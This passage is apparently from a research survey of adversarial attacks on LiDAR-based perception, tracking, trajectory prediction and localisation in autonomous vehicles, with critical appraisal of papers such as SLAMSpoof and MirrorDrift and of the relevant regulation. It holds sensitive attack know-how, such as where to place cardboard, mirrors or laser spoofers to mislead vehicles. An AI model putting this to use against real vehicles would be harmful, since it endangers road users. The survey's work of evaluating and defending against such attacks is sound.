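*Adversarial Geometric Attacks for 3D Point Cloud Object Tracking* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses surface curvature to select important points, pushes them in or out of the surface, and then rotates the whole cloud slightly. With full access to the P2B tracker, the attack lowered its success on KITTI from 53.3 to 29.6 and its precision from 68.4 to 37.1. On nuScenes, success fell from 39.0 to 27.6 and precision from 39.9 to 26.8. When transferred to BAT, the attack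 lowered success by up to 47.0% and precision by up to 47.2% on KITTI, and by up to 22.5% and 27.0% on nuScenes.

If those percentages are relative, BAT's performance on KITTI fell slightly more than that of P2B, whose success score fell by 44%. Rotating the point cloud also rotates the object in it, so testers should rotate the true box by the same angle and report how much of the loss remains.

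The frequency-domain attack works on the cloud's overall shape. It connects neighbouring points into a graph and splits their coordinates into low frequencies, which vary slowly across the graph, and high frequencies, which vary rapidly. It alters only the lowest third of the frequencies, on the theory that different trackers all rely on coarse shape. The attack lowered P2B's success on KITTI from 53.3 to 28.9, almost the same as under the geometric attack. When transferred to other trackers, it lowered BAT from 65.3 to 48.7 and M2Track from 67.4 to 50.9.

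*Black-box Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attack For 3D Object Tracking* (2025) criticises earlier attacks on these trackers for altering points indiscriminately, and *Joint Adversarial Attack* (2026) attacks the trackers by removing and moving points at the same time to imitate defects in real data. The usual benchmark gives the tracker a correct box in the first scan, but in a vehicle that box has to come from a detector, which may also be under attack.

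### Vehicles that share their detections

A second vehicle can detect objects that the first one misses. Damanaki and colleagues tested this on V2V4Real, a dataset of real drives with two vehicles, a Tesla and one called Astuff. Each vehicle ran the detector SECOND, and the tracker combined their boxes. The PGD attack moved points by up to 20 or 25 cm. At 25 cm, the Tesla's detection mAP fell from 48.8 to 1.6.

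The table gives sAMOTA, a tracking score that penalises missed objects, false tracks and changes of identity. The researchers developed ARLOT themselves, while the other two shared trackers already existed.

| Attack | Tesla alone | V2V4Real tracker | DMSTrack | ARLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 80.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| Tesla, 20 cm | 33.7 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| Tesla, 25 cm | 19.1 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 70.5 |
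| Both vehicles, 20 cm | 33.7 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Both vehicles, 25 cm | 19.1 | 40.1 | 42.2 | 46.1 |

Most of the protection comes from having a second vehicle that is not under attack. With the Tesla under attack at 25 cm, sharing alone raises the score from 19.1 to 66.8, and ARLOT adds only 3.7 points. The abstract's "up to 23.3%" is a relative gain in a related score, AMOTA, over the weaker of the two existing shared trackers. With both vehicles under attack and an extra defence switched on, ARLOT scored 14.7, compared with 11.9 for that tracker and 14.0 for the stronger one, DMSTrack.

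ARLOT tries to repair the positions of the boxes before tracking them. For each axis, it takes the detected centres *x* and looks for repaired centres *u*:

$$\min_u\; \|Lu-Lx\|^2+\|u-c\|^2, \qquad (Lx)_n=\sum_v (x_n-x_v)$$

The first term preserves the layout of the boxes relative to one another. The second pulls each box towards an anchor *c*, which is the other vehicle's estimate for the same object, or the box's own position if only one vehicle sees it. ARLOT links every box to every other with equal weight, so the solution for *N* boxes is simple. If *d*_n = *c*_n − *x*_n is the disagreement for one box and *d̄* the average disagreement,

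$$u_n = x_n+\bar d+\frac{d_n-\bar d}{N^2+1}$$

If one of ten boxes is 50 cm from its anchor and the other nine match theirs exactly, the repair moves the displaced box by 5.4 cm and each of the nine correct boxes by 5.0 cm. It can therefore reduce an offset shared by all of one vehicle's boxes, such as an error in that vehicle's own position, but it does almost nothing for a single displaced box. ARLOT's gains under attack may come more from its matching, which tries to match any unmatched tracks to another set of boxes.

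The attack altered only point clouds, and both vehicles sent their detections unaltered. The test did not cover a vehicle that deliberately sends false boxes, which would be harder for ARLOT to handle because those boxes would become anchors.

### From a shifted box to a false prediction

Trajectory prediction relies on each object's recent positions, speeds and headings. Earlier attacks on this task required the attacker to drive a car along a precisely calculated path. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a parked car instead. Ordinary objects placed around the car distort its detected bounding box, so the victim's software predicts that the car is about to pull out.

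A wrong prediction is harmless if the predicted path leads away from the victim. Lou and colleagues therefore searched for object locations *L* that bring the predicted path *Ỹ* as close as possible to the victim's planned path *P*, averaged over the speeds *v* at which it might approach:

$$\max_L\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\text{Interference}(\tilde Y^v, P^v)\big]$$

Two observations made the search manageable. The first is that the most recent state has by far the most influence on the predictors they studied, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which each use five past states. Altering only that state reduced the average distance between the two paths from 6.3 to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and to 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. Altering only the oldest state left AgentFormer's distance at 5.9 metres. The attack can therefore concentrate on one point on the road, whatever the victim's earlier speed.

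Nearby objects also distorted bounding boxes in predictable ways. Positions mostly moved by less than a metre, while headings fell into clusters, including one in which the car appeared to face backwards. PGD could then search for a harmful change within the measured range, and a matching step looked for object locations that would produce it.

In 100 nuScenes scenes, replayed at half to one and a half times the recorded speed, the attack made up to 63% of predicted paths cross the victim's planned path with 2,000 queries. This share is the reported "collision rate", and no vehicle crashed in the test. The rate reached 31% when the attacker optimised against Trajectron++ and the victim used AgentFormer. The planner's reactions are a better guide to the danger. With only 100 queries, more than half of 400 plans changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

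Lou and colleagues then put two pieces of cardboard near a parked car and drove a test car past at 5 or 10 km/h. They counted a trial as successful if the planned path changed by more than a metre on average, and 18 of 20 trials succeeded. Cardboard in random places failed in all ten trials. However, the driving software processed the recorded data afterwards, so the car never reacted to the false prediction.

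The attack was also sensitive to position. Moving the cardboard 10 cm reduced it to three successes in five trials, and moving it 30 cm reduced it to one. Shifting the victim's path a metre to either side gave two or three successes in five. The samples are very small, but they suggest that the attack would often fail in ordinary traffic. Its effect also fades once the vehicle passes the chosen point, and a vehicle that brakes there may soon continue normally.

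The implausible headings suggest a defence. A car with wheelbase *L*_w, speed *v* and maximum steering angle θ can turn by at most

$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta}{L_w}$$

between scans. With the paper's values of 2.5 metres and 1 radian, a car moving at 1 m/s can turn by only 3.6° in a tenth of a second, so a box that reverses direction can't be right. This check caught 178 of 400 attacked scenes and lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%. Running the detector five times with random parts of the network switched off lowered it further, to 18%, but needs much more computation. Retraining the predictor on attacked data achieved only 35%. PercepGuard, an existing consistency check, noticed 4 of the 400 attacks.

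None of these tests involved an attacker who adapted to the defence. The search already restricts headings to a chosen cluster, so an attacker could restrict it further to headings that pass the check. It is unknown how effective the attack would then be.

### When a missed detection causes a crash

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reaction changes what its sensors detect next, so the outcome depends on when an error occurs as well as how large it is. A common measure is time to collision, the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed.

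In this example, a vehicle is closing on a slower car at 10 m/s, and the gap is 40 metres at time zero. Emergency braking starts when the time to collision reaches 1.2 seconds and slows the vehicle by 6 m/s every second. Without an attack, braking starts at 2.8 seconds, when the gap is 12 metres. The gap shrinks by 8.3 metres during braking, which leaves 3.7 metres. In a second case, an attack hides the car for a while. The tracker runs at ten scans a second, deletes the car after two missed scans and needs three new scans to confirm it again.

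| Car hidden (seconds) | Confirmed again (seconds) | Gap when braking starts (metres) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 12.0 | Stops closing with 3.7 metres to spare |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 2.2 | 12.0 | The same |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 | Contact at 7 km/h |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | Crash at 29 km/h |

Hiding the car for one second has no effect if it happens early but causes a crash if it happens late. A count of missed detections would be the same for both attacks. If the tracker kept predicting the car's position for a full second after losing it, braking would start on time in every row. But it would also keep tracking a phantom object for a second after the attack stopped.

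The calculation leaves out the delay before the brakes act and assumes that nothing slows the vehicle before emergency braking begins. Cruise control or a planner would normally start braking gently well before then.

### Braking and cruise control in simulation

In 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* reported an early test of driving decisions, using recorded drives in Apollo's simulator. False obstacles made a moving vehicle brake hard and kept a stationary one from starting to move.

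Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) examined the controllers more systematically in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*. Their simulated vehicle had emergency braking with a threshold of 1.2 seconds and cruise control that kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. They ran six kinds of scenario, including motorway following, stop-and-go traffic and another car cutting in, 120 times each without an attack, then repeated the scenarios with errors in the detector's output. They never altered a point cloud, so the study shows the effects of such errors but not whether an attacker could cause them.

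Hiding the car ahead did the most harm. In motorway following, gaps in detection of more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs, compared with none before. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and the lowest time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. A simple formula shows why 0.6 seconds matters so much. If the car ahead keeps its speed, braking at deceleration *a* from a time to collision τ, after a delay *t*, avoids a crash only when the closing speed is at most

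$$\Delta v_{\max}=2a(\tau-t)$$

With *a* = 6 m/s² and τ = 1.2 seconds, the limit is 14.4 m/s. A delay of 0.6 seconds halves it to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

Phantoms caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. The vehicle never hit anything as a result, but another vehicle could have hit it from behind. Most of these phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When detections flickered on and off between scans, the vehicle alternately braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% when another car cut in.

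Some of the figures are inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the runs without an attack, yet the time to collision in those runs never fell below 1.6 seconds, and braking should trigger only at 1.2 seconds. Deceleration in the same runs reportedly stayed below 6.0 m/s², but in a later comparison it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of either the runs or their braking events. Overestimating distance by 20% delayed braking by an average of 0.5 seconds, although at a constant closing speed it should cause a delay of only about 0.2 seconds. The mechanisms are plausible, but the percentages need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

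Ganiuly and colleagues also tried safeguards that leave perception unchanged. One rule, which allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames, cut false braking by 63.7%. An attacker can defeat this rule by keeping the phantom in place slightly longer, and the phantoms in ATLAS last 3.2 seconds. The rule also makes the vehicle react later to a real obstacle that suddenly appears. At ten frames a second the delay is 0.2 seconds, in which a vehicle moving at 108 km/h travels six metres.

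Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced collisions in motorway following from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. That seems worthwhile under attack, but an attacker could easily obstruct traffic if vehicles slow down at every sign of instability.

*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents software for more complete tests. The software connects CARLA to a traffic simulator and a simulator of radio messages between vehicles. It can alter point clouds, forge satellite positions, fill the messages with "ghost" vehicles, and pass the data to outside driving software.

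The published results come from a much simpler test of the detector SECOND on recorded frames. The results for moved and added points match those for CARLA in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, so they are not independent evidence. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues do not report measurements of braking, collisions or time to collision, or any results for the forged messages. The framework can support closed-loop evaluation, but nobody has yet published one using it, so citing it as a closed-loop evaluation would be misleading.

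### What the rules require

The main rules on vehicle cybersecurity don't prescribe an adversarial test of perception. UN Regulation No. 155, which applies to new vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other countries, requires the manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system and assess the risks to each vehicle type. Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures, and the authority checks a sample of those measures on a vehicle.

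An annex to the regulation lists threats that the risk assessment must consider, including forged messages from other vehicles or positioning satellites. It also lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. LiDAR spoofing fits that description, but the regulation specifies no attack, dataset or maximum success rate for it.

ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021 that manufacturers often use to show that they meet the regulation, describes the engineering process in more detail. Developers following it analyze threats, set security goals, and provide evidence that the finished product meets them. Penetration testing is one of the suggested methods, and the standard doesn't prescribe any particular technology. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements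 for the AI system and support them with a reasoned argument and evidence, including evidence of robustness, but they choose the tests and pass marks themselves.

A manufacturer that rates LiDAR spoofing as a serious risk has to add a countermeasure and test it, but one that gives good reasons for rating the risk as low may get approval without running any of the attacks described here. The approval certificate is therefore not enough to tell whether a vehicle's perception has faced an adversarial test. Finding out requires the risk assessment's entry on sensor manipulation and the test report behind it.

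## Testing localization and mapping

A self-driving vehicle has to know its position precisely. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that a car reaches the lane line when it is 0.29 metres off course on a local road or 0.74 metres off on a motorway. Many vehicles get the necessary precision by aligning LiDAR scans with a map or with each other. Most alignment software solves a geometric problem and contains no trained network, so an adversarial test measures how far an attacker can shift the alignment.

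### Aligning two scans

The iterative closest point (ICP) algorithm looks for the movement that best lays one point cloud over another. It starts from a guess of the vehicle's position and repeats four steps:

1. Place the new scan on the map according to the current guess.
2. Pair each scan point with the nearest map point.
3. Find the shift and rotation that make the squared distances within the pairs as small as possible.
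4. Update the guess, and stop once it hardly changes.

Suppose a map contains posts at 10, 12 and 17 metres along a road. The vehicle is at 1.5 metres, so it measures the posts 8.5, 10.5 and 15.5 metres ahead, but it first estimates its position as 0 metres.

| Round | Posts placed at (m) | Nearest map posts (m) | Shifts needed (m) | Average shift (m) | New position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
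| 1 | 8.5, 10.5, 15.5 | 10, 10, 17 | 1.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 9.33, 11.33, 16.33 | 10, 12, 17 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 |

ICP pairs the second post with the wrong map post in round 1, but the average still moves the estimate in the right direction, and round 2 corrects the pairing. If an attacker adds one false point 11.5 metres ahead, ICP pairs it with the post at 12 metres and converges to a position of 1.25 metres, an error of 25 cm.

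Most systems discard pairs that are further apart than a set limit, but a strict limit can discard the correct pairs. With a limit of one metre, only the wrong pair would remain after round 1, and the estimate would settle at −0.5, two metres from the true position. The limit has to be loose enough for the system to correct a poor first guess, so the system can also accept false points that are just inside it.

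### Places that fail without an attacker

Many LiDAR systems use a point-to-plane version of ICP, which measures the distance from each point to the surface around its partner. Hulchuk, Bayer and Faigl (2026), in *LiLi*, give the quantity to minimise as

$$C(R,t)=\sum_i \big(n_i^\top(Rp_i+t-q_i)\big)^2$$

where *R* and *t* are the rotation and shift, *p*_i is a scan point, *q*_i its partner on the map and *n*_i the direction perpendicular to the surface there. Sliding along a flat wall leaves the distance to the wall unchanged, so walls beside a road don't fix the vehicle's position along it.

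Suppose 1,000 points lie on the walls of a straight street and 20 on a sign that faces the vehicle. Leaving rotation aside, those 20 points alone determine the vehicle's position along the street. If an attacker makes the sign appear half a metre further away, the estimate moves back by half a metre, although fewer than 2% of the points have changed. If the attacker hides the sign, the remaining points cannot determine that position.

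A uniform tunnel naturally has this problem. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains that lidar readings of the walls constrain the estimate of sideways movement but not of movement along the tunnel. On a 430-metre round trip through a tunnel, Hulchuk and colleagues found that a system using an older method to detect such ambiguity failed, while one using their own method succeeded. Simulated places can also be too bare. In *DMAVA* (2026), the open-source driving software Autoware gave inconsistent positions in one part of a virtual map until the researchers added walls.

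A tester therefore needs to run the system without the attack on the same stretch of road. The system may already fail there, even if it performs well on average over the whole route.

### From alignment to a trajectory

LiDAR odometry estimates movement by aligning each scan with earlier ones, then adds up the estimates, so small errors accumulate. SLAM also builds a map, and can correct the accumulated error when it recognises a place it has visited before. Other systems align each scan with a map built in advance. Autoware does this with the normal distributions transform (NDT), which divides the map into cells and summarises the points in each cell as a normal distribution, so it doesn't have to pair individual points. Many systems also use an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation without measuring the surroundings.

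The usual score is absolute trajectory error (ATE), which some papers call absolute pose error. If *e*_k is the distance between the estimated and true positions at scan *k*,

$$\text{ATE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e_k^2}$$

*Radar Odometry for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2023) points out that absolute trajectory error (ATE) doesn't show where or when an error occurred. For example, if a car's estimated position is off by 3 metres for ten scans and by 5 cm for the rest of a 10,000-scan drive (about 17 minutes), the ATE is only 0.11 metres. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 14 metres during the second in which its estimated position was 3 metres off.

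The same ten scans in a 20-second recording would give an ATE of 0.67 metres. A brief failure can therefore have little effect on the ATE of a long recording but account for almost all of it in a short one. Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, criticise the measure for this sensitivity to a few outliers.

Before computing absolute trajectory error (ATE), testers usually shift and rotate the estimated trajectory to fit the true one as closely as possible. An attack that moved every position one metre to the left would therefore add nothing to ATE, even though a car following a map would be in the wrong place throughout. A brief heading error, by contrast, can keep increasing ATE after the attack ends. If an attack turns the estimated heading by one degree and then stops, the estimated position is about 17 metres off after another kilometre.

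Relative pose error compares the estimated and true movement over short stretches instead. *TACO* (2026) shows that both measures can rank a badly distorted trajectory above one that has mostly kept its shape. For a safety test, it is more useful to report the largest error and how long it stayed above a limit such as 0.29 metres.

### A learned attack on ICP

Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024), in *Prepared for the Worst*, used a differentiable version of ICP to train a network to move the points of a scan so that ICP makes the largest possible error. The training rewarded position error and penalised only movements beyond a chosen limit, which some points still exceeded slightly.

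The attack was tested on about 32 km of recorded drives from Boreas, a dataset collected by repeating one route for a year in all kinds of weather. ICP aligned each scan with a map from an earlier drive. The table gives the average position error in metres.

| Change to the scan | Limit 1 m | Limit 3 m | Limit 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All points shifted the same way | 1.16 | 3.14 | 5.07 |
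| Points shifted perpendicular to their surfaces | 1.31 | 3.57 | 5.21 |
| Learned attack | 1.86 | 4.47 | 6.48 |

The second row hardly counts as a failure of ICP, because if every point moves one metre to the left, the best alignment moves by a metre too. At the one-metre limit, this simple shift accounts for 1.16 of the 1.86 metres, so the learned attack adds only 0.70 metres.

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the maximum possible error isn't an upper bound, since an older mathematical method found larger errors in some built-up places. Zhang and colleagues also left out scans on which ICP didn't converge, and these may include some of the worst failures. They tested ICP on single scans, without odometry or an IMU to reject an implausible jump.

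The attack is more useful for finding vulnerable places. With a one-metre limit, the error stayed below 2.2 metres along most of the route but reached 3 to 5 metres at some spots, including several near car parks with few landmarks. A place lined with trees was much more resistant. A tester with limited time could use a map of these errors to decide where to try a physical attack.

### False points in recorded drives

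In *SLACK*, Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) attacked a complete SLAM system, Google Cartographer. They trained a network to add points that resemble moving objects, then ran Cartographer on altered KITTI recordings and simulated CARLA drives. As controls, they randomly deleted or displaced a similar number of points. The table shows the absolute trajectory error (ATE), presumably in metres, for seven of the twelve drives.

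| Drive | No attack | Random removal | Random displacement | SLACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 1 | 415.7 | 600.6 | 342.3 | 665.7 |
| KITTI 5 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| KITTI 6 | 5.3 | 127.6 | 144.3 | 142.5 |
| KITTI 8 | 196.5 | 197.0 | 191.6 | 194.6 |
| KITTI 9 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 31.0 | 221.7 |
| KITTI 10 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 48.6 | 109.0 |
| CARLA 1 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

The attack did clearly more damage than random changes on KITTI drives 5, 9 and 10. On drive 6, deleting a few random points was almost as harmful, which suggests that Cartographer was already close to failing there.

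Cartographer was also more than 100 metres off on four of the ten KITTI drives before any attack. These included drives 2 and 8, where its errors were 139 and 196 metres, so these two drives are poor evidence that Cartographer can resist the attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it did resist on both drives because the vehicle returned to earlier places, which let Cartographer correct its errors.

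On drive 9, the attack's measured effect depends heavily on the choice of score. The attack raised the absolute trajectory error (ATE) from 12 to 222 metres, but the relative pose error fell from 1.77 to 1.49. Most short stretches may therefore have been no worse than before, and a few wrong turns in the estimated trajectory could have sent the rest of it in the wrong direction.

This attack assumes full access to the scanner's data, for example through a malicious software update. Someone with that much access might be able to falsify the vehicle's position directly. The paper is also unclear about how many points the attack needs. The figures in its results are 0.017 to 0.14% of the scan, but the figure in a picture of a CARLA attack is 0.8%.

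### Laser spoofing against a moving vehicle

*SLAMSpoof* was an early test of localization on a moving vehicle with a real LiDAR. Nagata and colleagues calculated which points fix the vehicle's position in the direction where it is least constrained, such as those on a sign in a street, then looked for parts of the route where these points cluster within the 80° sector that one spoofer can alter. In simulation, removing points with a spoofer at a randomly chosen position caused an average error of 1.1 metres, compared with 14.1 metres at the calculated position. Adding false points caused average errors of 0.7 and 11.0 metres, respectively.

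A later test attacked a small ground vehicle and compared three systems. KISS-ICP uses ICP, A-LOAM matches edges and flat surfaces, and hdl_localization uses NDT to align scans with a prebuilt map.

| System | Error with points removed (m) | Error with points injected (m) |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The abstract's claim of errors above 4.2 metres for all three systems is true only for removal. All the errors are far larger than the 0.29 metres needed to put a car on the lane line, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The LiDAR was an older model without protection against foreign pulses, no system used an IMU, and Nagata and colleagues ignored everything more than 50 metres away, including distant landmarks.

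The reported error may be too low because it was measured from each attacked position to the nearest point on the normal path, which largely misses errors along the road. For example, if a car on a straight road estimates its position as ten metres behind its true position, it could brake too late for a junction, yet its measured error would be close to zero.

### Hiding the landmarks

Some newer alignment methods use neural networks that learn to recognise distinctive places in both scans and pair those, instead of pairing nearest points. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacked three such networks by hiding the regions that contributed most to the match.

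Researchers deleted up to ten regions, each up to three metres wide, from recorded KITTI scans. A pair of scans counted as correctly aligned if the error was below 0.3 metres and 0.5°. For D3Feat, the share of correctly aligned pairs fell from 73% to 57%, and the average error rose from 0.10 to 0.54 metres. For GeoTransformer, the share fell from 94% to 79%, and the error rose from 0.07 to 0.68 metres. For HRegNet, the share fell from 66% to 53%, but the average error showed no clear trend.

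Smaller attacks affected GeoTransformer much less. With five regions 2.1 metres wide, tested at various angles, it still aligned up to 91.5% of the pairs. The strongest results came from large sheets all along a street, which would be conspicuous, so they provide little evidence of how well a discreet attack would work.

For a physical test, Lao and colleagues drove a platform with a 16-beam LiDAR along a road and covered selected objects with material that absorbs the laser's infrared light. Hiding one region raised GeoTransformer's error between two scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres, and it estimated that the vehicle had barely moved. But they had searched the recording for a particularly vulnerable pair of scans, so this result shows only that such places exist. HRegNet's error rose from 1.1 to 2.3 metres, but its trajectory was already badly distorted before the attack.

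Lao and colleagues note that driving platforms don't yet use these networks for localization, so they also tested Autoware's NDT. Digitally removing six regions at a crossroads caused errors of 0.28 metres at one position and 0.5 metres at the next. An error of 0.5 metres is enough for a vehicle to reach the lane line on a local road but not on a motorway. Satellite positioning gradually corrected the error once the vehicle left the area.

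Retraining the networks on up to 1,000 attacked samples brought the share of correctly aligned pairs close to its original level. The results don't show whether an attacker could defeat the retrained networks by searching for new regions to hide.

### Why mirrors get past pulse recognition

Some newer LiDARs add a fingerprint to their pulses so they can recognise them, which makes it much harder to inject fake points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato and colleagues injected 6,523 points into an older 16-beam sensor but only 113 into one with fingerprinting. A foreign signal can still match the fingerprint by chance. They explain that a more complex fingerprint would need more laser energy, which could endanger people's eyes.

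*MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses a mirror beside the route instead of foreign signals. The mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulses towards real objects and back to the sensor. Each pulse returns with the right fingerprint and the correct travel time for its path, but the sensor calculates position as if the path were straight, so it records a "ghost point" behind the mirror. Checking the fingerprint doesn't filter out this point because the pulse is the LiDAR's own, and randomising the pulse timing doesn't help because the attacker never has to predict it.

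Turning the mirror slightly from side to side moves the ghost points between scans. As long as they stay within the pairing limit, the alignment software treats their movement as the vehicle's own. The table gives the absolute trajectory error (ATE) in metres. All columns except the last come from simulation.

| System | No mirror | Random position | Best position found | Best position, blocking only | Best position, ghost points only | Outdoor test |
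|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.31 | 0.19 | 3.26 | 6.03 |
| FAST-LIO2, with IMU | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 3.46 |
| GLIM, with IMU | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 0.13 | 2.29 | 4.77 |

A mirror also blocks the view behind it, but the two columns that separate these effects show that blocking does almost no harm. A test that only deletes the points behind the mirror would therefore miss the attack.

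The outdoor test used a moving electric wheelchair and a recent LiDAR with pulse fingerprinting. Nagata and colleagues compared the estimates with accurate satellite positions. FAST-LIO2 and GLIM were several metres off even though both use IMUs, so combining LiDAR with inertial data isn't a reliable defence on its own. Nagata and colleagues also report a second set of outdoor figures, from 6.9 to 10.7, but describe them once as heading errors and once as maximum deviations, so the size of the largest jump is unclear.

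In simulation, the attack lost most of the benefit of choosing the mirror's position when the mirror was more than three metres from the route. The outdoor LiDAR covered only 120°, so ghost points probably made up a larger share of each scan than they would with 360° coverage. Wind kept the researchers from using their motorised mirror outdoors, so they moved one by hand.

They suggest adding sensors or filtering out ghost points but test neither. Existing filters generally assume that mirrors don't move. MirrorGuard, a defence that flags unusually dark phantom objects, might identify some ghost points, but its published tests cover detection, not localization.

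### Moving false walls and an inertial check

The attack in *SLAMSpoof* needed places with few landmarks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a laser attack for places with many landmarks. It injects a flat or corner-shaped wall, whose points all push the alignment in a consistent direction, and makes the wall appear to move towards and away from the sensor. In simulation, the error was largest when the wall moved almost as far between scans as the pairing limit allowed. A test report should state that limit, because changing it can greatly change the attack's effect.

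They added the attack to recorded drives from a university campus, placing the spoofer at 100 positions along each of three routes. They counted an attack as successful if the absolute trajectory error (ATE) reached at least three metres. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of trials, averaged over KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, and a stationary curved wall succeeded in 22.8%. This threshold is about ten times the error that puts a car on the lane line, so an attack counted as a failure could still have been dangerous.

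In an indoor test with a real LiDAR, the attack's success rate was close to 100% against all three systems. However, the 100 "runs" for each recording reprocessed the same data with different random starting values, so they show that the result is stable for those recordings, not that the attack would work in 100 different places.

The indoor test also used the VLP-16, an old 16-beam LiDAR. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* tested seven LiDARs, and the VLP-16 was the only one into which attackers could inject a pattern of their choice. D-SLAMSpoof is therefore a serious threat to robots with older sensors, but MirrorDrift is more worrying for robots with newer sensors.

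The same paper tests a countermeasure called ISD-SLAM, which compares the motion estimated by SLAM with the motion measured by inertial sensors or the wheels. It combines the disagreements in direction and speed into one score:

$$D = w_1E_{\text{direction}} + w_2E_{\text{speed}}$$

When *D* exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores SLAM and relies on the other sensors, then restarts SLAM after the attack. In ordinary fusion, by contrast, false LiDAR data can continue to influence the combined estimate.

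In simulated attacks on two validation routes, the system caught 97% of the attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also prevented the sudden growth in position error. But the share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the data was under attack, these figures would mean false alarms on about 4% of the clean data. Because attacks are rare in ordinary driving, almost every alarm there would then be false.

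Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights is difficult when the route isn't known in advance. They didn't test an attacker who keeps the disagreement below the threshold. An attack that added a false sideways speed of 0.1 m/s would take about three seconds to move the estimate by 0.29 metres. Whether ISD-SLAM would detect it depends on how low the threshold can be set without constant false alarms, since inertial sensors drift too.

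Cars may have more ways to determine their position than the robots in these experiments. *SoK* notes that modern driving software combines satellite positioning, inertial sensors, LiDAR odometry and visual SLAM, which reduces the effect of falsified satellite signals. The same redundancy could limit a LiDAR attack, as satellite positioning did in the Autoware test. ISD-SLAM's comparison should in principle also work against mirrors, because it doesn't depend on how the false points got into the scan, but the published test covers only laser spoofing.

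## Testing the recognition of human actions

Networks that recognise human actions from 3D data take either point-cloud videos or skeletons as input. A point-cloud video is a sequence of raw point clouds, with no labels showing which body part each point belongs to. A skeleton is a short list of joints, such as elbows and knees, whose positions other software has extracted from the sensor data. Most published attacks on these networks target skeletons, and none appear to target raw point-cloud video.

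Skeletons and point-cloud videos are easy to confuse as inputs because researchers often use the same recordings for both. For example, "tested on NTU60" can refer to either input. NTU60 contains more than 56,000 depth-camera recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions. In *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that read skeletons from this dataset. In *Point 4D Transformer Networks for Spatio-Temporal Modeling in Point Cloud Videos*, Fan, Yang and Kankanhalli tested a point-cloud network on it. Each skeleton frame has 25 joints, or 75 numbers, while each point-cloud frame has 2,048 points, or 6,144 numbers.

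### How a point-cloud video network works

Fan and colleagues designed their network, P4Transformer, to avoid following individual points, which appear and disappear as an arm or leg turns.

From every second frame, P4Transformer picks 64 points that are spread as widely as possible. Around each one it collects the neighbouring points in that frame, the frame before and the frame after. Each neighbour has an offset from the chosen point in space and time. The network multiplies the offsets by a learned matrix *W* and pools the results into one description of the local area:

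$$F = \text{pool}\;\; W\,(\delta_x,\delta_y,\delta_z,\delta_t)^\top$$

A 24-frame clip produces 12 × 64 = 768 of these descriptions. Attention then combines them. The network computes three vectors for each area *i*, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, and updates the area with a weighted sum over the whole clip:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{C})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{C})}$$

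where *C* is the length of the key vectors. Areas that match get large weights, so the network can relate a hand in one frame to the same hand ten frames later without tracking any points. After five such layers, max pooling merges the areas into one description, and a small network names the action. For a longer video, P4Transformer averages its predictions over several clips.

Two of these steps could help an attacker. Max pooling let a few critical points decide PointNet's output, and here it could let a few local areas decide the output. The rule for picking widely spread points also favours isolated ones, so a false point away from the body is likely to become the centre of a local area.

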